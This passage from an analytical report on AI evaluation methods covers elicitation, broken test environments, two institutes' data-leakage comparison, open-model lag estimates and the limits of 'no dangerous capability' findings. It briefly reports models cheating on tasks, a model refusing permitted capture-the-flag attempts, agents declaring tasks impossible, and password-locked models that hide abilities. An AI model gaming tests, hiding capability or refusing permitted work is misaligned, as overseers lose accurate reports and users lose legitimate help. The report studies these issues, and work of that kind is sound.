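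The statistical model can also hide differences between the two agents by averaging them. It estimated a separate effect for each model only for temperature. For removing bash, it estimated one effect for both, although the raw results suggest that the change hurt Model E more. If a change harms one agent but not the other, the average understates the harm to the first.

Neither agent solved much more than a tenth of Cybench, which also limits what the results can show. A change can't reduce a score that low by much, and it can't raise it much either if the remaining tasks are out of reach. A stronger model might gain more from a good prompt or lose more from a missing tool. The results are good evidence that these changes made little difference to these agents on these tasks, but weak evidence about other changes, agents or tasks.

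### Environment faults

Sometimes an agent fails because the test environment is broken. The analysts' usual measures of behaviour, such as repeated actions, would not catch this, so they also searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found possible faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's.

The report describes these percentages inconsistently. In the section on faults, they appear to be shares of failed attempts, since that section treats each attempt at each task as a separate case, with 790 per model. In the key findings, they are 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, and UK AISI repeats this wording. The two shares can differ greatly, because an agent may fail a task in one attempt and solve it in the next. The first description is more likely to be correct, because it comes from the section that explains the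 count. The key findings also omit that the search covered only Intercode.

If the percentages refer to failed attempts, they give a rough upper limit on how much the faults could have lowered the scores. In the prompt tests' comparison run, Model F failed about 344 Intercode attempts and Model E about 257. About 137 of Model F's failures and 33 of Model E's would then have involved possible faults. If all of those attempts had succeeded, Model F's score would have risen from 56.5% to about 74% and Model E's from 67.5% to about 72%, which would put Model F ahead.

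The real effect was surely smaller, because the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways and some flagged attempts would have failed anyway. The word "timeout" can also appear when an agent starts a hopeless calculation, as one did when it tried to factor a very large number. The search could also miss faults that produced a different message. Both models worked in the same environment, so Model F's higher rate must partly reflect what it tried to do there.

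Tasks 7 and 79 both had such faults. In Task 7, the agent had to download a file that opened in an ordinary browser, but the sandbox could not resolve its web address. Both models failed all ten attempts. In Task 79, the prompt gave the name of a file the agent was meant to use as encrypt.txt instead of encrypt.py, and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

A separate scan by a language model flagged problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard Intercode tasks (those with an average success rate below 50%) and in very few easy ones. Some of these tasks may have been hard because the agents could not reach the internet. It is also possible that the difficulty exposed the problem, because an agent that is stuck may be more likely to try to install new software and so discover that it has no connection.

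Such faults are a hidden form of under-elicitation, because the prompt, tools and token budget can all look generous while the agent lacks a file it needs. They can also make other settings look unimportant. If a missing file blocks every approach the agent knows, the agent scores zero on that task however the tester changes the prompt or budget, so the task adds nothing to the measured effect of either. This may partly explain the exercise's null results.

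### The three proposed practices

Seah and colleagues' first recommendation is to try different settings on a handful of representative tasks before the full test, to find the best ones for each model. Model E's results changed with temperature, which is a good reason to do this. But a quick trial can detect only large effects. With five tasks and ten attempts at each, chance can shift the measured difference between two settings by up to about 20 points, so the tester may choose a setting that scored best by chance.

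The second practice is to set the token limit past the point of diminishing returns, using results from a comparable model to find that point. Choosing a comparable model is difficult. A limit based on Model E or F would have been about 1 million tokens, far too low for the models of late 2025.

The third is to check that agents have what they need to complete every task, by examining the environment, the task and the transcripts. The report suggests considering whether to exclude tasks on which agents repeatedly meet faults and fail. Repairing the faults is better where possible, because dropping only the tasks that agents failed raises the score. If a tester excludes a task, the fair approach is to exclude it for every model, including any that worked around the fault. If two institutes exclude different tasks, their scores for the same benchmark will be based on different sets of tasks.

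## When two institutes test the same models separately

After the 2025 exercise, Singapore and South Korea each tested the same models with their own pipeline to see whether they would get the same results. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reported in January that a first round was complete. Baek, Noh and colleagues published the full results in June 2026 in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The study is the closest thing yet to a controlled comparison of two government testers.

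### Twelve scenarios, two pipelines

The institutes tested whether agents leak information during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve. In one of Singapore's scenarios, the agent has to schedule a follow-up meeting with an outside company and email everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting contain a private remark about suing the company. The agent has to remind its own colleagues about the lawsuit without revealing it to the company.

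Each scenario had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and some for handling data safely. Both institutes used the same criteria, the same judge model and the same three agent models, with ten runs per model in each scenario. The judge, a fourth model, read the transcript and marked each criterion, and it also simulated the user. Baek and colleagues don't name the agent models, but Models A and B are closed and Model C is open-weight. Both scaffolds used a ReAct loop, but the institutes built the rest independently.

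| | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | built in-house | built on Inspect |
| Limit per run | 60 steps | 150 messages |
| Tools | simulated or locally installed | live or locally installed |
| Simulated user | scaffold alternates between agent and user | agent must call a tool named ask_user |

Steps and messages are different units. A turn with one tool call produces two messages, the agent's and the tool's, so 150 messages allow about 75 such turns. Korea's limit was therefore probably looser. Korea's agents also had to decide to consult the user, whereas Singapore's scaffold gave the user a turn automatically.

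The table shows the runs that met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Scenarios | Model | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 16.7% (10 of 60) | 15.0% (9 of 60) |
| | B | 58.3% (35 of 60) | 35.0% (21 of 60) |
| | C | 23.3% (14 of 60) | 26.7% (16 of 60) |
| Korea's six | A | 21.4% (12 of 56) | 20.0% (12 of 60) |
| | B | 36.4% (20 of 55) | 31.7% (19 of 60) |
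| | C | 19.2% (10 of 52) | 18.3% (11 of 60) |

Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points. The sixth, Model B on Singapore's scenarios, differs by 23.

### Model B's missing 23 points

The two institutes' results for Model B differed mainly in correctness. The model met 292 of 320 criteria in one pipeline and 274 in the other, and those 18 extra misses left it with 14 fewer fully correct runs. Its safety results were nearly identical. It was fully safe in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's.

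The all-or-nothing rule turns a small difference into a large one. If a run has $m$ criteria and the agent meets each with probability $q$, independently of the others, then it passes the whole run with probability

$$q^m$$

Singapore's scenarios had about ten criteria per run. Counting correctness and safety together, Model B met 95.4% of the applicable criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 92.1% in Korea's. The formula converts those rates into run pass rates of 62% and 44%, not far from the actual 58% and 35%. If the institutes had reported the same runs by the share of criteria met, readers would have seen them nearly agree about Model B.

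It is unclear why Model B missed more criteria in Korea. It may have asked the user too rarely or had trouble with the live tools. Baek and colleagues deliberately kept the differences between the pipelines to see the same data-handling problems under different conditions, so they can't say which difference mattered. They noticed that in about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with Model B, the simulated user slipped out of its role and offered to do the agent's work. Those runs generally recovered after a few turns, apparently without harm to the scores.

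The judge may also have contributed to the gap, even though both institutes used the same one. Human reviewers checked a tenth of the runs, or 36 per institute, and disagreed with the judge on 3 of 408 criteria in Singapore's runs and 18 of 408 in Korea's. Singapore's three disagreements were in three different runs, so an error rate below 1% per criterion affected 8% of the runs checked. For Model B on Singapore's scenarios in Korea's pipeline, the reviewers checked only six runs and disagreed with the judge twice. Six runs are too few to show how much of the gap the judge caused.

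A standard test of 35 successes against 21 gives $p \approx 0.01$, but it treats all 60 runs as separate pieces of evidence. They are ten runs in each of six scenarios. This doesn't matter much for a claim about these six scenarios. For a claim that Singapore's pipeline gets more out of Model B in general, it matters a lot, because one awkward scenario could account for up to ten of the 14 lost successes. The usual correction divides the number of runs by

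$$1 + (n - 1)\rho$$

where $n$ is the number of runs per scenario and $\rho$ is how strongly runs of one scenario in one pipeline resemble each other, beyond the difficulty that both pipelines share. With $\rho = 0.2$, an invented but modest value, 60 runs are worth about 21 and $p$ rises to roughly 0.13. It is also the largest of six gaps, and the largest of several gaps will often look impressive by luck.

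### The runs that Singapore left out

On the Korean scenarios, Singapore's step limit stopped 4 of Model A's runs, 5 of B's and 8 of C's. The scoring rule excluded unfinished runs, so the table shows 56, 55 and 52 runs instead of 60. None of Korea's runs hit its limit.

If the 17 runs count as failures, Singapore's rates change as follows.

| Model, Korea's scenarios | Singapore, as published | Singapore, cut-off runs as failures | Korea |
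|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| B | 36.4% | 33.3% | 31.7% |
| C | 19.2% | 16.7% | 18.3% |

The middle column is recalculated from the published counts and is not given by Baek and colleagues. By this rule, the pipelines differ by at most one run in 60 for every model. Some of this agreement is luck, because two identical pipelines with a true success rate of 30% would typically differ by several percentage points. Clustering applies here too, so a simple test would overstate the evidence that the pipelines match.

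The 17 runs probably all came from one scenario, because leaving them out removed 24, 30 and 48 correctness criteria from the three models' totals, or six per run for each model. The scenario was most likely flight booking, in which the agent has to use a travel website, pay and add the flights to a calendar. Singapore's agents made more model calls there than in any other scenario. One model averaged 59, just under the limit of 60. The highest average in Korea's pipeline was 63, so Singapore's limit would have cut off many of those runs.

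Leaving out the cut-off runs weakens one of the more striking results in the report. In Singapore's pipeline, the share of flight-booking criteria met was almost 70 percentage points higher for Model B than for Model A. If all the cut-off runs came from this scenario, that comparison is based on only five runs of B and six of A, and Model C's score is based on two. The average excluded runs in which the agent got stuck on the website and ran out of steps, but counted runs in which it got stuck and gave up as failures.

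### Which model was most correct

On the Korean scenarios, the most correct model also differed between the two pipelines. Model B met the most correctness criteria in Singapore's pipeline (93.5%, against 86.4% for Model A), while Model A met the most in Korea's (90.2%, against 84.5% for Model B).

The reversal probably comes from six of Model B's runs in Korea's pipeline, which met none of the correctness criteria. Model A had no such run. At the average number of criteria per run, those six runs would account for about 40 of the 62 criteria that B missed. The exclusion rule does not explain the reversal, because B would still lead A in Singapore by 86.5% to 81.3% even if the cut-off runs had met no criteria. By number of fully correct runs, the models are effectively tied in both countries, with B ahead 41 to 40 in Singapore and A ahead 42 to 40 in Korea.

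The safety scores have a different problem. A pipeline that gets less out of a model can make it look more careful, because an agent that fails early never gets the chance to leak anything. The judge marked a safety criterion "not applicable" if the agent never reached the relevant step. For Model C on the Korean scenarios, it did so for about 2.5% of safety criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 19.1% in Korea's. In one run, an agent read only the titles of some software issues and not the sensitive text inside. The judge credited it with protecting the data, but the human reviewer said the test had not taken place.

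### What UK AISI and CAISI have published

Britain and the United States have published nothing as controlled as this. They have published separate results for a few of the same models, mostly open-weight ones, which any institute can download and run. (According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, CAISI has recently become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The results below carry the old name.)

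Two Chinese models allow a side-by-side reading. CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. On 8 July it published CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. UK AISI covered both models the same month in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
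| Cyber tasks | 70 short tasks of its own; the 32-step range The Last Ones | 285 hard capture-the-flag challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond); for GLM-5.2 also 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine (ExploitBench) |
| Scaffold | undisclosed | Inspect's built-in ReAct agent, adapted for ExploitBench |
| Budget per attempt | 2.5M tokens; 100M on the range | 1M "weighted" tokens; 300 agent messages on ExploitBench |
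| Attempts per task | 5; 10 on the range | undisclosed |
| Hosting | not the developers' own service; otherwise undisclosed | CAISI's own cloud servers |
| Elicitation for open models | nothing specific | developers' recommended settings |
| GLM-5.2 | like Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on the range | like Opus 4.6 on cyber and GPT-5.2 overall |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | like Opus 4.5 on short tasks, below Sonnet 4.5 on the range | like GPT-5 overall |

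CAISI seems to have run each capture-the-flag challenge once, judging by its results. GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, which is 112 of 285 tasks, and the scores of the three closed models in the same table also match whole numbers of tasks. The standard errors are the size that one attempt per task would give. UK AISI averaged five attempts, but this difference affects only the precision of the scores.

The token budgets are much harder to compare, and the smaller number is probably the larger budget. CAISI defines weighted tokens as

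$$W = O + 0.23\,U + 0.02\,I$$

where $O$ is what the model writes, $U$ is the input it reads for the first time and $I$ is all the input it reads, with repeats. The weights roughly follow prices, since providers charge far less for text that the model has already processed. Consider an invented agent that writes 1,000 tokens per turn and gets 1,000 back from its tools. After 50 turns it has read about 2.5 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats, and has used up UK AISI's budget if that limit counts every token at full weight. By CAISI's count it has used only about 123,000 of its million. It could go on for about 190 turns, or some 36 million ordinary tokens, provided that its context window or compaction could cope with the history.

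In a footnote, UK AISI reports that it also repeated the short-task test on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per attempt, and each open model still matched the same closed ones. Absolute scores presumably rose, since UK AISI has found elsewhere that larger budgets raise them, but they seem to have risen for both open and closed models. A comparison between models in one pipeline can therefore still hold after a budget change that would make a comparison between pipelines unreliable.

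### How an institute turns scores into months

Both institutes summarise their results as a lag, the time between an open model's release and the release of closed models that were about as good. UK AISI looks for the closed model with the most similar score. CAISI fits a statistical model from educational testing, called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each task together:

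$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the ability of model $i$, $\delta_j$ is the difficulty of task $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the chance that model $i$ succeeds at task $j$. CAISI converts $\theta$ to a scale on which a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. It then compares the open model's score with the trend among US models. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800, Opus 4.6 at 999 and GPT-5.5 at 1260.

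The table gives the lags in months. The CAISI lags for GLM-5.2 are based on the release dates of the models that CAISI named as GLM-5.2's equals.

| Model | Institute | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | all domains | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | cyber | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | short cyber tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | cyber range | just under 7 |
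| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | five domains | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | short cyber tasks | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | cyber range | more than 7 |

UK AISI's headline figure is 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 it measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The last row doesn't fit that figure. On The Last Ones range, DeepSeek V4 Pro fell short of Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier even then. UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls there because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track during long tasks.

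For DeepSeek, even the five-month figure depends on how one reads the chart. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) places V4 Pro somewhere between Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, which would put the lag between five and eight months. UK AISI chose the shorter lag. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes Opus.)

### Elicitation or task choice

CAISI's headline figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months, and UK AISI's is five. Most of that difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. CAISI averaged over cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics, weighted equally, while UK AISI tested only hacking. For GLM-5.2, CAISI's figures for all domains and for cyber alone differ by two months, and UK AISI's figures for short tasks and for the range differ by almost three. Changing the tasks within one institute, with the same testers and methods, therefore makes nearly as large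 a difference as the one between the institutes. When both measured something similar, GLM-5.2's performance on cyber tasks, they arrived at about four months despite using different tasks, budgets and hosting.

Each government's choice of tasks follows from what it wants to know. NIST traces CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to the US AI Action Plan, which requires CAISI to test Chinese frontier models. CAISI's job also includes assessing the state of international competition, and an average over many fields suits that purpose. UK AISI wants to know how long defenders have before today's best hacking ability is available without safeguards, so measuring the lag in mathematics is of little use to it.

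Two hacking benchmarks can also rank the same models differently. A December 2025 CAISI report compared Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Kimi scored higher on CVE-Bench (50.5% to 42.2%) but lower on Cybench (40.0% to 49.5%). Two institutes that each ran only one of these benchmarks could have named different models as the clear winner.

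Elicitation could still move a lag by a month or two. If a tester gets less out of the open model than a skilled user would, the estimated lag is too long by

$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta\theta}{v}$$

where $\Delta\theta$ is the missing ability in points and $v$ is how many points the frontier gains per month. CAISI's figures suggest a value for $v$. V4 Pro, at 800, matched the frontier of August 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 1260 in April 2026, a gain of about 58 points a month. A shortfall of 100 points, enough to turn a true success rate of 54% into 40%, would add about 1.7 months. Equal under-elicitation of every model would roughly cancel out.

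UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did no elicitation work specific to them. CAISI did a little more, using the developers' recommended settings and running the mathematics tests with Z.ai's own prompt, which tells the model how to lay out its explanation, answer and confidence. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower, even though it is only a formatting instruction and the questions need no tools.

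CAISI also checked its set-up by reproducing the developers' published scores on the GPQA-Diamond question set for both models and on a mathematics contest for GLM-5.2. The matching scores are good evidence that CAISI installed the models properly. They don't show that its agent scaffold suited the models, because answering a question in one go doesn't use the scaffold's memory or tools. CAISI thinks its prompt, scaffold and token budget make its scores on SWE-bench Verified lower than other testers'.

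The largest disagreement about DeepSeek V4 Pro is between CAISI and DeepSeek. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old at the time, so it lagged by two months instead of the eight CAISI estimated. CAISI found the model weaker on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including some that are not public. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them to get this result. The weaker scores on those tests again point to task choice as the cause of the disagreement, although a scaffold that didn't suit V4 Pro could have widened the gap on the agent tasks.

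Giving every model the same token budget is also an elicitation choice, and it favours expensive models. UK AISI estimates that one attempt at The Last Ones with 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' prices. An attacker could therefore make 71 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus. If V4 Pro had even a 1% chance of finishing per attempt, at least one of those 71 attempts would succeed about half the time. No published result shows that its chance is that high, but ten attempts per model are too few to rule it out.

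### Kimi K3 and the choice of rivals

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3, on ExploitBench and a cyber range called The Last Ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. In ten attempts at the range, each with 100 million tokens, it reached step 17 on average and finished once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached 28.5.

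The institutes published one joint score per benchmark, so the exercise doesn't show whether they would have got similar results separately. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint exercise and 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier. The gap is about two standard errors if both figures are equally precise, so it could be due to chance or a small change in the set-up. CAISI took part in both tests, so the small gap is weak evidence that two separate pipelines would produce similar scores.

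The size of Kimi's deficit depends heavily on which US models it is compared with. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives Kimi 32.2% and the leading US models an average of 76.2%, a gap of 44 points. On the same benchmark, CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives Anthropic's Mythos Preview 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7% and Opus 4.8 38.1%. Kimi's score is 25 points below Mythos Preview's and 6 below Opus 4.8's. The joint assessment does not name the US models in its average, so readers can't tell how much of the higher figure comes from newer models and how much from other changes.

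The lag looks smaller in months. In UK AISI's earlier tests, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones, one fewer than Kimi K3. Opus 4.6 came out in February and Kimi K3 in July, so Kimi was about five months behind on this range. Both descriptions are accurate, because the lag measures how long ago the frontier was where the open model is now. When the frontier jumps, as it did in April 2026 with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the gap in points widens at once, but the next open model's lag may stay short because it is still catching up with models from before the jump. UK AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will match those jumps, so defenders can't estimate when one will reach Mythos Preview's level by adding four months to Mythos Preview's release date.

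### Other estimates

Other estimates of the lag mostly fall between three and nine months, but they concern different models and skills. Figueiredo (2026), in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, quotes Andrew Strait of UK AISI as saying in June that open models might be only five to seven months behind. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives four to eight months, based on external data rather than UK AISI's own tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and suggests that export controls and tighter defences against copying could stretch the lag to nine.

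UK AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short tasks. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses a cyber index from the research institute Epoch AI and finds that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scores where closed models stood six to seven months earlier. These figures don't establish that the gap is widening, because they come from different organisations using different tests, and UK AISI's own figures for one model range from four months to nearly seven.

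Together, the scaffold and the tasks can even reverse the models' ranking. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by A Security, an Israeli firm that put seven models into its own system of four cooperating agents and had each look for 14 planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% per run, or 13 flaws, while GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86%, or 12. A buyer who read only this test would conclude that the open models were ahead, but it is weak evidence about the frontier as a whole because it included no Anthropic models and A Security's set-up had already narrowed the search to 100 leads.

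### Joint testing of closed models

For closed models, two institutes can compare results only if the developer gives both of them access. In late 2024, the US and UK institutes worked together to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published joint reports.

Such access has since become less certain. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites Politico reports that in September 2026 the White House asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. The companies had not confirmed this when ITPro published. Earlier that month, Anthropic had given only US organisations access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, though UK AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release. If the US institute regularly tests models first, UK AISI may receive a later version or have less time for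 elicitation, and any difference between their scores will be harder to interpret.

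## Why a finding of no dangerous capability is hard to trust

A tester who runs short of time for elicitation will tend to report a low score, and on a dangerous-capability test a low score looks like good news. If an agent fails every hacking task, the obvious conclusion is that the model can't help anyone break into a network. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out what it needs in order to hold for cyberattacks. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them.)

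### From failure to absence

Stripped down, the argument runs like this:

1. The agent failed the test tasks.
2. The tasks stand for the dangerous activity, so a model that could help with that activity would pass them if someone elicited it well.
3. The tester's elicitation was at least as good as a capable misuser's would be, both now and for as long as the model stays in use.
4. Therefore the model lacks the dangerous capability.

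Anyone with the logs can check that the agent failed the tasks, but it is harder to establish that the tasks represent the danger, because nobody can carry out the dangerous act as a test. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of an amateur building a bioweapon with a model's help. Testers can't test that directly, so they may check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Hacking tests represent the danger better, since breaking into a practice network is fairly similar to breaking into a real one. Experts can also inspect the tasks and debate them before anyone runs a model.

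A finding of no dangerous capability depends mostly on the elicitation premise, which is a claim about what other people could get the model to do, including people who haven't started work yet. Testers know which prompts, scaffolds and budgets they tried, but not what an attacker will try next year. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), misuse tests work only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, which may require keeping some models and tools out of attackers' hands.

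The premise that a model lacks a dangerous capability becomes even harder to defend over time. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reviews a safety case that rests partly on a model's inability to act stealthily. It lists the objection that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add stealth that the tested model lacked, rates this objection "High", and leaves it unresolved. The safety case still holds because it relies mainly on oversight and other safeguards, and the review describes a strong argument for dropping the inability claim altogether.

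### Success and failure as evidence

A model that fails a dangerous-capability test in one set-up may still succeed in another, whereas a single success is enough to show that it has some of the capability. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore models this kind of testing as a way of estimating a lower bound on a model's capability.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to put numbers on the difference. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a round of testing reports the capability if the model has it, and $q_0$ the chance that it reports the capability if the model doesn't. The result then multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by

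$$\frac{q_1}{q_0} \ \text{ if positive}, \qquad \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0} \ \text{ if negative.}$$

Weak elicitation lowers $q_1$, while undetected cheating and careless marking raise $q_0$. The values in the table are invented.

| Round of testing | $q_1$ | $q_0$ | A positive result multiplies the odds by | A negative result divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation, careful scoring | 30% | 1% | 30 | 1.4 |
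| Strong elicitation, careful scoring | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9.9 |
| Strong elicitation, careless scoring | 90% | 50% | 1.8 | 5 |

A test with weak elicitation provides strong evidence of a dangerous capability when it finds one, but almost no evidence that the capability is absent when it doesn't. Careless scoring, by contrast, mainly makes positive findings less reliable.

Kaur also derives how much evidence a negative finding should supply. A regulator who thinks missing a real danger is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, should accept a negative finding only if it divides the odds of danger by at least 100. On the table's values, with careful scoring, that takes about two independent rounds of strong elicitation or about thirteen of weak elicitation. Thirteen runs of the same weak scaffold wouldn't be enough, because they miss the same capabilities and so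 supply less evidence than thirteen independent rounds.

Kaur objects to dismissing every clean result. Suppose 520 prompts produce no harmful output, and the question is whether the model's harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. The clean result is then 1.4 times as strong, as evidence, as a single harmful output would have been. A model with a 1% rate should produce about five harmful outputs, so seeing none is surprising. But this example concerns how often a model does something, and governments testing for dangerous capabilities mostly want to know whether it can do it at all, under any elicitation. On that question, Kaur agrees that a reproduced success is strong evidence and that a null result is almost no evidence when successes are rare.

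### When two institutes disagree

If one institute records three successes in ten attempts at a serious attack and another records none in ten, averaging the two gives 15%, which describes neither institute's pipeline. An attacker can copy the pipeline that worked, so the positive finding should stand, provided that the institute behind it has ruled out cheating and scoring errors and can repeat the result in fresh attempts. Averaging makes sense only if the pipelines were effectively identical. In that case the difference could easily be luck (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.21$), and 3 in 20 is the better estimate of the success rate, but the model still has the capability.

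Checking for cheating matters a great deal here. Counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts as successes raised its estimated time horizon more than twentyfold, and a figure inflated that way would be no proof of a dangerous capability. METR relied on evidence from outside the test to conclude that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

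Testers can also go too far in explaining successes away. In guidelines from 2024, METR allowed evaluators to alter and rerun a suspiciously easy task only if the code had a clear bug or if people also found the task much easier on a second try. A high score alone was not enough to show that a model had memorised the answer.

Two institutes that assume different attackers can reach different findings and both be right, but readers can't tell unless both publish the details. Anthropic has said that its scores on some tests are not directly comparable to METR's. The critique *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* attributes this to weaker elicitation at Anthropic. That is only an assumption, but the critique's demand for an explanation is fair, because readers who don't know the cause can't tell which score is closer to the model's maximum capability.

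### No successes in ten attempts

Even with perfect elicitation, a handful of failures proves little. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the failures, at the usual 95% standard:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation is rough for small $n$. Here are the exact values.

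| Attempts, all failures | Highest compatible success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a true success rate of up to about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who also gets ten tries has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that that chance is at most 10%, a tester needs to see about 285 failures in a row.

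Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat absence as a hypothesis to be formally tested. The tester chooses a success rate that would be worrying, then checks whether the results can rule it out. They applied this test to published data and found that several widely cited negative findings used too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them. They also propose a sequential version that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average if the capability is truly absent.

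Pooling attempts over many tasks is only partly reassuring because it limits the average success rate, not the rate at each task. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 71 tasks, those 355 failures put its average success rate below about 0.8%. But a model with a 26% chance of success at one task and no chance at the others would average under 0.4%, and that one task may be the dangerous one.

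Kaur also warns against inflating $n$ by counting dependent steps as separate trials. An expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A hundred turns within one agent attempt are one trial too. To run a second, the tester has to start again from the beginning.

All these limits apply to one pipeline. If the sandbox lacks a file that the attack requires, a fully capable model could fail ten thousand times.

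### What can support a negative finding

A tester can make a negative finding more convincing by showing that the elicitation was good. One sign of good elicitation is that performance levels off as the token budget grows, especially if other scaffolds do no better. In November 2025, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple one with compaction, and both seemed to do worse than METR's scaffold, although the tasks were not exactly the same. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any technique or tool known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this independently.

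Another check is a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the capability. Kaur regards this as necessary for estimating $q_1$ and finds that laboratories almost never report the result. METR's 2024 guidelines suggested a stricter version, in which evaluators train a model to hide its abilities until it sees a password, then test whether their procedure brings out those abilities without the password. UK AISI has had a simple control for The Last Ones since Mythos Preview finished it in April 2026. If a later model fails, the reason can't be that the range is impossible, but the scaffold may still suit Mythos Preview better than the later model.

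Transcripts show whether an agent tried to solve the task. UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts from nine models that attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times each, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. One model, B4, refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It typically entered its apology in the flag submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. Three others made a tool call in fewer than 75% of their messages. On ten tasks that no model solved, they often declared the task impossible, asked for more information or gave the user instructions. Two models barely used their reasoning mode even though UK AISI had set it to high.

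A success rate shows none of this. If B4 failed a task ten times and three of those attempts were refusals, it made only seven real attempts, and the highest success rate compatible with the results rises from 26% to 35%. If all ten were refusals, the test provides no evidence of B4's ability on that task. UK AISI accepted that it could not judge B4's ability on tasks the model had not attempted. The study did not show whether fixing the refusals would have raised the score, and a language model's scan of some of the messages was only spot-checked. Scanning 90 long transcripts for one kind of statement cost about £30, so scanning all 6,390 would cost roughly £2,100, which is affordable for a test that informs government decisions.

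After finding such failures, a tester has to decide which ones to attribute to the model. METR's 2024 guidelines sorted failures by how easily someone could fix them.

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester should do |
|---|---|---|
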